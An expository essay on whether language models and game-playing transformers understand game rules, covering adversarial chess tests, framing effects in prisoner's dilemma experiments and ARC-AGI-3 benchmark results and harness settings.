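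The opponent plays White and always moves legally. For each move available to it, it checks how much probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply. It then plays the move for which that probability is highest. It wins the test if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. Each test began after ten moves from a training game, counting both players' moves, and the researchers ran 1,000 tests per model. These are the results for three models trained in the usual way, to predict the next part of the record:

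| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary new games | Fails against random moves | Fails against the searching opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million by online players | 99.85% | 11% | just under 40% |

Against the searching opponent, the model trained on 10 million random games played for about 51 further moves on average, making about 26 of them itself. At its usual error rate of 0.14% per move, it would have made an error in about 4% of such games, but it made one in 97%. Its legal play in ordinary games was a very poor guide to how it would do against an opponent trying to make it fail.

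Some of these failures are less serious than others. About half of this model's failures were false announcements that the game was over. Many models also failed abruptly after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. This may have more to do with how the network encodes long sequences than with chess. But the attack on the model trained on 10 million random games usually succeeded well before that limit.

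The model trained on online games appears much safer, which seems to contradict the Othello results, where random games produced the better model. Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that a model that plays sensible moves tends to steer the game back towards positions it has seen. When they began games with 20 random moves instead of moves from a training game, the model's failure rate rose to 67%, and with 60 it rose to 86%.

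These results also make the near-perfect detour scores for Othello less reassuring. One of the detours Vafa and colleagues used was to play the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, and in chess this was usually no more effective than playing at random. The Othello model passed that weak test, but nobody has reported trying the searching opponent on it. The model might well pass that test too, because Othello has simpler rules than chess, but its detour scores don't show whether it would.

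### Pieces in the right places and illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the chessboard from their models. They trained some of the models to predict the board as well, which let the probe read nearly every square correctly. The added training barely reduced the number of illegal moves. The model trained this way on 10 million random games still failed 98% of the time against the searching opponent.

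In another attack, the opponent chose moves that would make the probe as wrong as possible about the board. If the model relied on what the probe was reading, this should have caused many illegal moves. Against most models, the attack was less effective than random play. Of the illegal moves made by the model trained to predict the board, 95% were also illegal on the board that the probe read, so the model played them even though it contained the information needed to reject them.

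Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have little causal effect on the moves. This seems to conflict with the intervention in Othello, but the two experiments examined different layers. Li and colleagues changed the board from the middle of the network onwards, while Balogh and Jelasity decoded it from the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. The board could have influenced the move in earlier layers and still be decodable in the last layer, where it no longer has an effect. Balogh and Jelasity also didn't directly test whether altering the board changes the moves. Their results are good evidence against trusting a probe of the last layer, but they don't show that the chess models never use a board.

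The types of error suggest another explanation for the illegal moves. As with the trapped knight earlier, a player can know where every piece is and still misjudge which moves are legal. Few of the errors required a mistake about where the pieces were. Two of the most common were choosing a piece that couldn't legally move and breaking a more complicated rule, such as by placing a king next to the other king. The searching opponent produced more errors of this kind than the weaker attacks did.

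### Whether a partial board is partial comprehension

A model trained on game records is trained only to predict the next move, so it does not need a complete representation of the board or a complete set of rules. It can do very well with a collection of shortcuts. One might be that a square is full once it has appeared in the record, which is always true in Othello. Another might be that a disc that changed colour recently has not changed back, which is usually true. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work that found such rules of thumb inside an Othello model. Together, the shortcuts could produce a representation of the board good enough for a probe to read and for an intervention to change, but still give the wrong answer when an unusual sequence of moves makes several of them fail at once.

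Whether this amounts to comprehension depends on which part of our definition we consider. These models cannot state any rules, since they can output only moves. The Othello model trained on random games tracks the state, and the interventions show that the tracked state guides its moves, which seems to be partial comprehension. The case is weaker for the championship model, because its legal play depends so heavily on the game following a familiar course. None of these experiments changed the rules, so we don't know whether any of the models could predict the effects of a rule change. The closest tests were the attempts to transfer the board to new tasks, and the models did poorly on them.

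A player can partly understand a game without knowing all its rules. A child who knows how every chess piece moves, but not that a piece shielding the king must stay put, for example, partly understands chess. The child's mistakes are easy to predict, because they all come from one missing rule that a teacher could explain in a sentence. Nobody can yet describe so simply what the chess models are missing. Balogh and Jelasity had to search for positions in which the models fail, and the failures varied with the training data. Models trained on random games mostly made illegal king moves, while those trained to predict the next move in large collections of real games had more trouble with pawns.

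A large language model's training data includes the rules of chess as well as an enormous number of recorded games, but the model may still choose its moves by the same kind of shortcuts, learned from those games.

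## Changing the payoffs, labels or wording of a game

An experimenter can expose a learned shortcut by running two versions of a game that differ in one respect and comparing the model's moves. How a player who understands both versions should respond to the difference depends on whether it affects the game mechanism.

A *mechanism-preserving* change leaves the mechanism as it was. The experimenter can rename the actions, list them in another order, tell a new story, or multiply every payoff by the same positive number. Here is the prisoner's dilemma with Circle for Defect, Square for Cooperate, the order reversed and the payoffs ten times as large:

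| Your points | Other player chooses Circle | Other player chooses Square |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose Circle** | 10 | 50 |
| **You choose Square** | 0 | 30 |

Circle earns more whatever the other player does, just as Defect did. A player who was cooperating to encourage the other to cooperate has the same reason to continue, because every gain and loss has grown by the same factor.

A *mechanism-altering* change can leave the wording alone and change what the actions earn:

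| Your points | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **You defect** | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating now earns one point more whatever the other player does, so a player who had been defecting for the points should stop.

An audit needs both mechanism-preserving and mechanism-altering changes. A program that always cooperates, or always copies its partner, passes every mechanism-preserving test because the edits don't affect its play. A model whose play shifts with any edit to the prompt may pass a mechanism-altering test by accident. The reversed round that separated a calculating player from a copier in the naming game was a mechanism-altering change.

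### Larger and smaller payoffs

A player that understands a game may still play differently when the payoffs are multiplied, because it may care about more than points. Suppose a player would give up 3 points to avoid betraying anyone. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains only 1 or 2 points, so this player cooperates. When the payoffs are ten times as large, defecting gains 10 or 20 points, so it defects, even though it has understood both games. But a player that values each of the other player's points at half of its own would play the same way in both games, because its concern for the other player grows along with the payoffs.

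Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese, with 40 games in each setting. The actions had neutral names, although the software also gave each player a cooperative or a selfish personality. This was the basic table:

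| Your penalty | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 6 | 0 |
| **You choose B** | 10 | 2 |

The numbers are penalties, so A is defection. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Haiku showed no clear pattern. Huynh and colleagues explain the overall pattern by citing a theoretical result that low stakes favour defection. They explain Mistral's play by pointing out that defection is the dominant strategy. Because a change in either direction can be explained, the results provide little evidence about comprehension. Changing the language also often reversed a model's behaviour. *FAIRGAME* (2025), which introduced the software, had already reported differences between languages.

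The table is also a prisoner's dilemma if its numbers are read as rewards, but then B is defection. A selfish model that mistook the penalties for rewards would therefore keep choosing B and look like a steady cooperator. The paper lists the payoffs in the order that applies to rewards.

Huynh and colleagues suspect that Haiku misread the smallest payoffs in Vietnamese and maximized its penalties. But with those payoffs Haiku leaned towards A, which always brings the smaller penalty in the table above. Their explanation would fit the table of smallest payoffs as printed in the paper, where the 0 and the 1.0 are swapped. In that version, B is better for each player whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. The swap is probably a misprint. If the prompts contained it, though, the change in payoffs altered the mechanism it was meant to preserve, and the extra defection at low stakes was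 a mistake.

### The story and the numbers

An early experiment varied the story and the payoffs separately. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, combined four games with five stories: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives, a joint environmental commitment, two colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

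The games differ only in how they rank temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and the sucker's payoff (S).

| Game | Order of payoffs | Action that is better whatever the other does | GPT-4's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | None | Defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | None | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's delight | R > T > S > P | Cooperate | Cooperate |

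GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where a player can only lose points by defecting. The story affected its choices more than the game did, though neither affected them much. GPT-4 chose according to the payoffs except in the story about friends, where it cooperated in all four games. Llama 2's choices depended on both the story and the game.

GPT-4 usually defected when defection dominated and cooperated when cooperation did, but this doesn't show that it understood the games. A much simpler rule, choosing the action with the largest possible payoff, produces the same choices. Lorè and Heydari suspected that the size of R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, had a strong influence. A test made up only of games with a dominant action can't distinguish this rule from understanding. The dominant action earns more whatever the other player does, so the largest payoff always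 belongs to it.

A stag hunt against a partner who is known to defect would show whether a player is following this rule or working out the best reply. R is the largest payoff, so a player following the rule would cooperate and earn S, while one working out the best reply would defect and earn P.

### Disguising a famous game

Researchers also change the wording to stop a model from repeating what it has read about a game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* calls the two actions blue and yellow, as in the human experiments it imitates, and its prompts don't mention prisoners or the name of the game. Fontana and colleagues also left out the name but kept the words Cooperate and Defect.

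Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested which surface changes to a game affect how a model plays it. Two copies of a model played each other for 50 rounds, mostly with three to five runs per version. They first removed a sentence that stated the equilibrium, then the name of the game. Next they doubled the payoffs and added one, so that 5, 3, 1 and 0 became 11, 7, 3 and 1. Finally they replaced Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The incentives stayed the same throughout. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

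| Version | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Name removed as well | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled as well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral labels as well | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when one of the actions was called Cooperate. Removing the game's name did not change their play, so a prompt that omits the name but keeps the action labels may not disguise the game well.

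Llama 3 8B's play changed earlier. It defected in 98% of rounds when the game was named, so an observer would have credited it with understanding that defection dominates. When the name was removed and the payoffs were rescaled, it cooperated in every round. Its defection evidently depended on recognizing the textbook game.

Disguising games with neutral labels did not reveal a hidden ability to calculate. Across 48 randomly generated games with such labels, Qwen2.5 72B's overall mix of actions came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games, and Llama 3 70B's in none. A single disguised game is also weak evidence of how a model plays under neutral labels. Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in 47% of rounds of the disguised prisoner's dilemma, but in at most 1% of rounds in each of six other dilemmas with the same labels.

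Changing the labels may not stop a model from recognizing a game by its structure. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the naming game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most recognized it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a name that had just matched. Barrie and Törnberg therefore doubt that unusual symbols would hide the game, and suggest inventing a new game.

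Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the naming game, answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that recognizing a game doesn't prove that memory determines the moves. A model might recognize the game and still follow the prompt, although they concede that this is hard to test conclusively. They also asked models whether they faced one player or a population. The models always answered one player, as the prompt implied, whereas most published work on the naming game involves populations.

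Bin Tareaf offers some support for this reply. He asked 12 small open models to name several games from their instructions, and a model's ability to do so predicted none of the behaviour he measured. This is weak evidence, since a model may draw on memories it doesn't report. Recognition isn't necessarily a fault either. A chess player who recognizes an opening and remembers a good move may also understand the position.

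### When the familiar answer stops paying

Recalling an answer is clearly a problem when the answer no longer fits the rules. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares. Otherwise, both get nothing. People often reject offers below about a third of the points, although accepting would earn them more.

Bin Tareaf changed one rule, so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. A responder who wants points should now reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it. A model that repeats the human pattern will also reject very low offers and accept generous ones. Only offers between about 30 and 40 points distinguish these two kinds of responder, and when models made their own offers, most responders never received one in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore presented nine fixed offers, from 10 to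 50 points, 20 times each.

Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason at length, set its threshold correctly. It rejected offers of 37 points or less in more than 95% of cases and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3 32B had no threshold under the ordinary rules but had one at 30 under the new rules, so it accepted 33 and 37 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, including 10 points.

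A total score can mislead here, so the full set of replies matters. Six of the nine offers were below 40, so a model that rejected every offer would be right at least two thirds of the time without using the numbers.

Bin Tareaf also made cooperation dominant in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3 32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Last-round defection is common in the ordinary game, but a player gains nothing from it under these payoffs.

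These models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the strongest current models do much better in unfamiliar games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) followed the advice to invent new games. Their software generates betting card games, and the models receive the complete rules. In one game, players may risk losing a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and each king in a hand subtracts 3 points from its score.

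Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. In 27 games for which the researchers could calculate an equilibrium, the leading models earned as much as equilibrium play would, while weaker models lost to it. Telling a model its opponent's strategy raised its margin by about 0.7 chips per game, as expected if models can use such information. A new game rules out a memorized solution, as Shadarevian and colleagues point out, but a model can still apply general knowledge of betting games, as a person who understands poker would.

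### What stability can show

Ashery and colleagues checked whether their naming-game results depended on the wording. They rewrote the prompt as a list of bullet points and as a narrative. They also replaced the letters with random strings of six letters and digits, using only sets in which the model was about equally likely to choose each string before it had any history. Populations still agreed on a name and still favoured some names over others.

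These checks show that the conventions did not depend on one prompt or on a preference for particular letters, but they don't show that the models used the payoffs. A program that copies the name its partner used most recently would copy a random string as readily as the letter F.

The order of the names also mattered. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for each player, but Bin Tareaf at first gave every player the same ten names in the same order. Six of his models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest his software could detect one. In the five models whose early moves he had kept, the players matched on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 interactions. When each player got its own shuffled list, these five models took between 75 and 129 interactions to reach a convention. All five still settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for the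 name itself as well as for its position.

A result that stays the same when the payoffs change can also count against understanding. When Bin Tareaf rewarded players for choosing different names, he reports that the finding was "not reversed", which he counts in favour of convention formation. If this means that the models continued to agree on a name, it is evidence of robustness but also of failure to use the payoffs, because players who understood that matching was no longer rewarded would not have maintained a convention.

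Stability in the prisoner's dilemma can be equally uninformative, since five of Bin Tareaf's 12 models cooperated in every round of the ordinary version.

Group averages can hide a similar problem. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large experiment in which people played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine open models and chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average cooperation was closest to the human figure. With 625 players on a grid, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, much as it had with people.

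The model's individual players behaved less like people. People on the grid cooperated in an average of 37% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. The model's players averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7. They also responded differently from people to how many neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. Giving them different personalities did not change the results. The average was therefore stable even though the pattern of decisions was wrong.

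Replacing a fifth of the model's players with programs that chose at random made the rise and fall of cooperation on the grid more like that among human players. Random choices can therefore make a group play more like people, so this similarity is poor evidence that any player understands the rules.

### When the format changes the result

Other studies have found large effects from changes that seem trivial. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, told models that they were strategic players who wanted to maximize their payoff, and varied how the prompt presented this description. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when the description was a plain paragraph and in 23% when it was a list of bullet points. Both rates are plausible for a strategic player, so an experimenter who had tried only one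 format would have had no reason to suspect that it affected the result.

The largest difference between any two of the three formats tested was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing the format of the game's history had a much smaller effect, which was clear only for GPT-5.2 (6 points).

Some of GPT-5.2's shift probably came from the players responding to each other. Changing the paragraph to a list moved its cooperation by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, but by an average of 27 points against four fixed programs. If the list makes one copy defect slightly more often, the other may retaliate, which is a sensible response to the state of the game. The 75-point shift therefore exaggerates how much the format affects each decision.

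Bin Tareaf's results suggest that such effects are less common than the striking cases imply. Presenting the same information differently had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the players were told had a significant effect in 56 of 111. But just swapping the order of the two actions reduced Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Each altered version was run only ten times, so the study could have missed smaller effects.

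Researchers disagree about which changes should make no difference. Ye and colleagues count a moral description of the game as another way of presenting it. Bin Tareaf, whose version labels one action as fair and the other as exploitative, counts it as a change of content. His classification seems better, because a player can infer from those labels how other people are likely to judge the choice.

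Whichever changes researchers make, they should claim no more than their tests support, as Ye, Cao and colleagues argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). They would accept modest checks for a simulation that only suggests ideas, but require the strictest checks for one that informs policy.

### People respond to framing too

Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which people, too, played the same game differently depending on whether it was described as a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour. If this doesn't prove that people misunderstand the payoffs, it would be unfair to conclude from similar behaviour that models do.

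The objection is right about many framing effects. A game's name can be evidence about how the other player will act, since that player has presumably read it too. Someone who expects a partner in a community game to cooperate, and wants to keep that cooperation going, has a good reason to play differently. GPT-4's cooperation with a friend could also be reasonable, since friends usually meet again. However, Lorè and Heydari report that GPT-4 appealed to the long-term relationship even though the game's description ruled this out, which looks more like a misreading.

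Human framing effects can also involve confusion. In the public-goods game, a change of wording altered how many people misunderstood the rules. A framing effect can therefore have several causes, and the experimenter has to find out which one produced it.

The best test uses a change that gives the player no reason to act differently. Reordering two actions qualifies because their order gives no information about the partner. Renaming them also qualifies if the partner is a program whose moves are fixed in advance, since the names cannot affect what it does. A model that still changes its play may know the payoffs but give them too little weight, or it may have matched them to the wrong actions. Asking the model what each action earns in both versions would help separate these explanations.

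A model that answers correctly may still be unsuitable for measuring cooperation. If its cooperation rate falls by 58 points when two lines of the prompt swap places, neither rate is a reliable measure of its general willingness to cooperate, however well it understands the game.

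## Games whose rules the player must discover

A model can't recall a solution to a newly invented game, but if the prompt contains the rules, the model only has to read them. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark leaves the rules out. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, launched it in March 2026. In each of its 135 small video games, the player has to find out what the controls do, what the objects are and how to win.

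Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of available actions. The actions have names like ACTION3, which don't describe what the actions do. In one game, ls20, the player must carry a symbol across a map to another object, changing the symbol on the way until the two match. Each game has several levels, and a later level may depend on a rule that the player could ignore in the first.

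### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize divides a human baseline for each level by the number of actions the player took, and squares the result:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and a model 100, for which the model scores 1%. It would have scored 25% with 20 actions and 69% with 12. A player who beats the human baseline can now score up to 115% on a level, and an unfinished level scores nothing.

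Later levels count more toward the game score. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline of 10 actions each. A player who finishes the first level in 8 actions and the second in 20, but never finishes the third, gets level scores of 115%, 25% and 0%. The game score is the weighted average, (115 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 27.5%.

The score counts actions because players use them in two ways, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) calls exploration and execution. A player first tries things to see what they do, then carries out a plan. Someone who learns quickly from each attempt needs few exploratory actions. A program that presses buttons at random may eventually finish the level, but it will take far more actions, and squaring the ratio leaves it with a score near zero.

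Random search did beat some of the games in that preview. A small neural network called StochasticGoose won the accompanying competition. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and it began one game with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing. It finished 18 levels in 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. An entry that used a language model finished only five levels, but it used just 11,890 actions. It scored 8.04%, while a search program that finished 13 levels scored 6.71%. The scoring was still preliminary, but it already rewarded using fewer actions, as ARC Prize wanted.

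An action count is still an indirect measure of learning. It doesn't include planning, so a model can test thousands of plans internally without raising its count. A model that recognizes the type of puzzle from its appearance may need few exploratory actions because it already knew most of the rules. Some levels are also easy enough that a player who misunderstands the rules can finish them quickly.

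### How people did

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants received about $130, plus $5 for each game they completed. They played each game only once and received the same information as the models.

The baseline for each level was originally the second-best human result. ARC Prize replaced it with the median, partly because an unlucky early choice in one game could put the best result out of reach however well someone played afterwards. The median includes only people who finished the level, so it represents a typical successful player rather than a typical player overall.

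ARC Prize revised or removed games that were too hard, so that every game in ARC-AGI-3 has been won by at least two people. On the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on these games.

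### Three ways to misunderstand a game

The leading models of spring 2026 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and what the models wrote as they played. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. Three kinds of failure recurred.

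The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not fit it into a general rule. In cd82, the player has a container of paint and must reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. Opus had identified by step 4 that ACTION3 rotated the container, and by step 6 that ACTION5 poured or dipped the paint. To win, it had to turn the container to face the right way and then dip it. Opus never combined the two actions this way and scored 0%, although it would have correctly answered a question about either one.

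Models also mistook the games for well-known ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the game about changing a symbol, as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It spent its actions testing things that matter in Breakout, and also scored 0%. In other replays, ARC Prize found the models comparing the games to Tetris, Pong, Frogger and Sokoban. A comparison with a known game can be a good first guess, but the models kept acting on it after it stopped fitting the game.

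The third failure is the most relevant to plausible play. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, which looked like a clean win. But it wrongly thought that clicking teleported the character it controlled, and the level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes. Opus decided to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

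Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea and then abandon it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but went on to consider whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

These diagnoses depend on what the models wrote, which may not be what produced their moves. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize used separate runs that prompted it to describe its thinking. ARC Prize doesn't say how often each failure occurred, or whether people fail in the same ways. But of the ten people who played ka59, two finished only the first level, as Opus did, and three finished none.

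### When the software forgets

OpenAI investigated similar failures by a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the testing software caused many of them. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

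OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarize old material instead of deleting it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This casts doubt on part of the earlier diagnosis, because GPT-5.5 may have kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing simply because it had lost its earlier answer. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for Opus's play in ka59, where Opus held on to its theory of the click for too long.

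ARC Prize now uses two setups, which ARC Prize defines in its testing policy. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, uses the memory features that a company built for its own model, such as keeping hidden reasoning and summarizing long conversations. The scores differ greatly:

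| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Fable's second score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup, but its figures for the other three models match the adapter scores. Everything else comes from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

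Comparisons that ignore the setup exaggerate how fast the models improved. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard setup. On the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

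At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter. The model and the games were the same, so an inability to work out rules cannot explain the 36-point gap. The standard setup also tests whether a model writes down the right information before losing access to it. With reasoning set to "none", the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%. That setting presumably left little hidden reasoning to keep, so keeping it can't be the whole explanation for the adapter's higher scores. Keeping a better record of the game itself probably made much of the difference.

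The adapter score is therefore the relevant measure of whether a model can discover a game's rules, if that memory counts as part of the player. In a simulation that wipes the model's memory between moves, the model will probably score closer to the standard result, or worse.

### What a near-perfect score supports

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Trial and error cannot produce play this efficient, and memorized solutions are unlikely because the scored games are not public and ARC Prize bars companies from keeping the data, though it admits that some may leak over time.

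Luck like Opus's in ka59 is also a poor explanation for a score of 100%. A model can sometimes finish one level with a false theory, but to finish every level efficiently, it has to get right the rules those levels depend on. Such a score is therefore much better evidence of understanding than a hundred plausible rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. But it is evidence only about the rules that mattered for winning, so a player with a perfect score may never have learned what happens when it pushes a block into a corner, if no level required it to.

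ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means at least matching the median human's efficiency on every level. That isn't strictly true under the new scoring, because a score of 115% on one level can make up for slightly lower efficiency on another. This hardly matters for models as far ahead as Astra.

The more important question is how much of the efficiency came from learning during the game. ARC-AGI-3's format has been public since the July 2025 preview, and companies could have trained later models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July. It cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have inferred them from the screen and its knowledge of such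 puzzles rather than by exploring. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

That result comes from one model on one private benchmark, and much stronger models have since appeared. But it shows why we can't tell from a low action count whether a model learned a mechanism or recognized it. Recognition is part of skill, in people too, and it can lead to a correct guess about the rules. But it is hard to predict what the model will do when a familiar-looking game works differently, as ls20 did for GPT-5.5.

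ARC Prize examined Astra's replays as well as its scores, but its report doesn't revisit the three failures. Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis for GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 either. A model with a perfect run cannot have won one level and then become permanently stuck on the next, but it could have won a level with a false theory and corrected it in time, or begun by mistaking the game for Pong. The replays could show how often that happens.

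The report describes notes that Astra chose to keep, which are some of the best evidence available. In a game called wa30, one note gave the turn number and the player's position, (24, 20), and said that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. In s5i5, the notes listed what each control did, where it was on the screen, and the order in which Astra planned to use several of them. A program could mark these entries like answers to comprehension questions, by comparing them with the real state of the game. ARC Prize gives only selected examples and doesn't report how often the notes were accurate. In the standard setup, a researcher could also change a note, for instance by swapping two controls, and see whether Astra's next moves followed the false note. This would be a simpler version of the experiments that altered a model's internal board, because the notes are in plain text.

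### Exploring first and answering questions afterwards

The WorldTest protocol separates learning a game from being tested on it. An agent first explores a world freely, then answers questions or performs tasks in a changed version of it. Since the agent doesn't know in advance what the test will be, it can't rely on learning only a route to the goal. AutumnBench applies this protocol to a collection of small grid worlds.

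A test like this would probably have caught Opus's mistake in ka59 right after the first level. GPT-5.5 correctly recognized that the player can switch to a second character, so the click that Opus took for teleportation may just have switched characters. If so, it would be enough to ask what is on the square where the first character stood before the click. A player could have finished the level in 37 actions with either understanding of the click, but one who believes in teleportation will say the square is empty, while one who understands the switch will say the character is still there.

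### Writing the rules as a program

Some researchers have the model write its theory of the game as a computer program, which anyone can run. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (July 2026) requires the program to take the current state and an action, and to return the new state and whether the level is over. The program must use general mechanics and may not load recorded observations. Otherwise, the model could write a program that stored every move it had seen with the result. That program would reproduce the record perfectly but contain no rules, much like Block's conversation machine.

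In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent writes such a program in Python, checks it against what has happened so far, simplifies it, and uses it to plan before taking real actions. With GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% on the standard setup, the system completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. The scores come from different sets of games, but ARC Prize considers the public set harder, so easier games don't explain the increase. The agent had code, memory and a procedure for checking its guesses, and the paper leaves measuring how much each contributed to later work.

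Zeng and colleagues used a similar method and reached 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. They used the stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which favours lucky runs. A high score can also reflect the understanding of the people who wrote the software the model uses. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with software made for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

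A program that reproduces every observed move may still be wrong about the next one, because different rules can fit the same moves, just as plus and quus give the same answers for small sums. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tests for this. Its system learned 283 rules for the 25 public games, with a median of 10 per game. Without further changes, those rules accepted every valid move in new sequences of play. Before the system simplified its theory, it accepted only 67% to 70% of valid moves on screens it had not seen, so looking for simpler rules seems to have helped it find rules that apply more widely.

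Rules that allowed anything to happen would accept every valid move, so the researchers also needed cases that the rules should reject. They altered a game called ft09 so that each click changed 110 or 146 squares of the screen instead of 38, and the learned rules rejected the altered moves. This tests the mechanism directly, but the test is easy because a program that only counted the changed squares would pass it. A click that still changed 38 squares, but the wrong ones, would be harder to detect.

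Noticing that a rule has changed also takes less understanding than predicting what the change will do. To test prediction, an experimenter could tell the model about the new click pattern and ask it to revise its program without playing again. Running the revised program alongside the altered game would show whether the model had changed the right rule and left the others unchanged.

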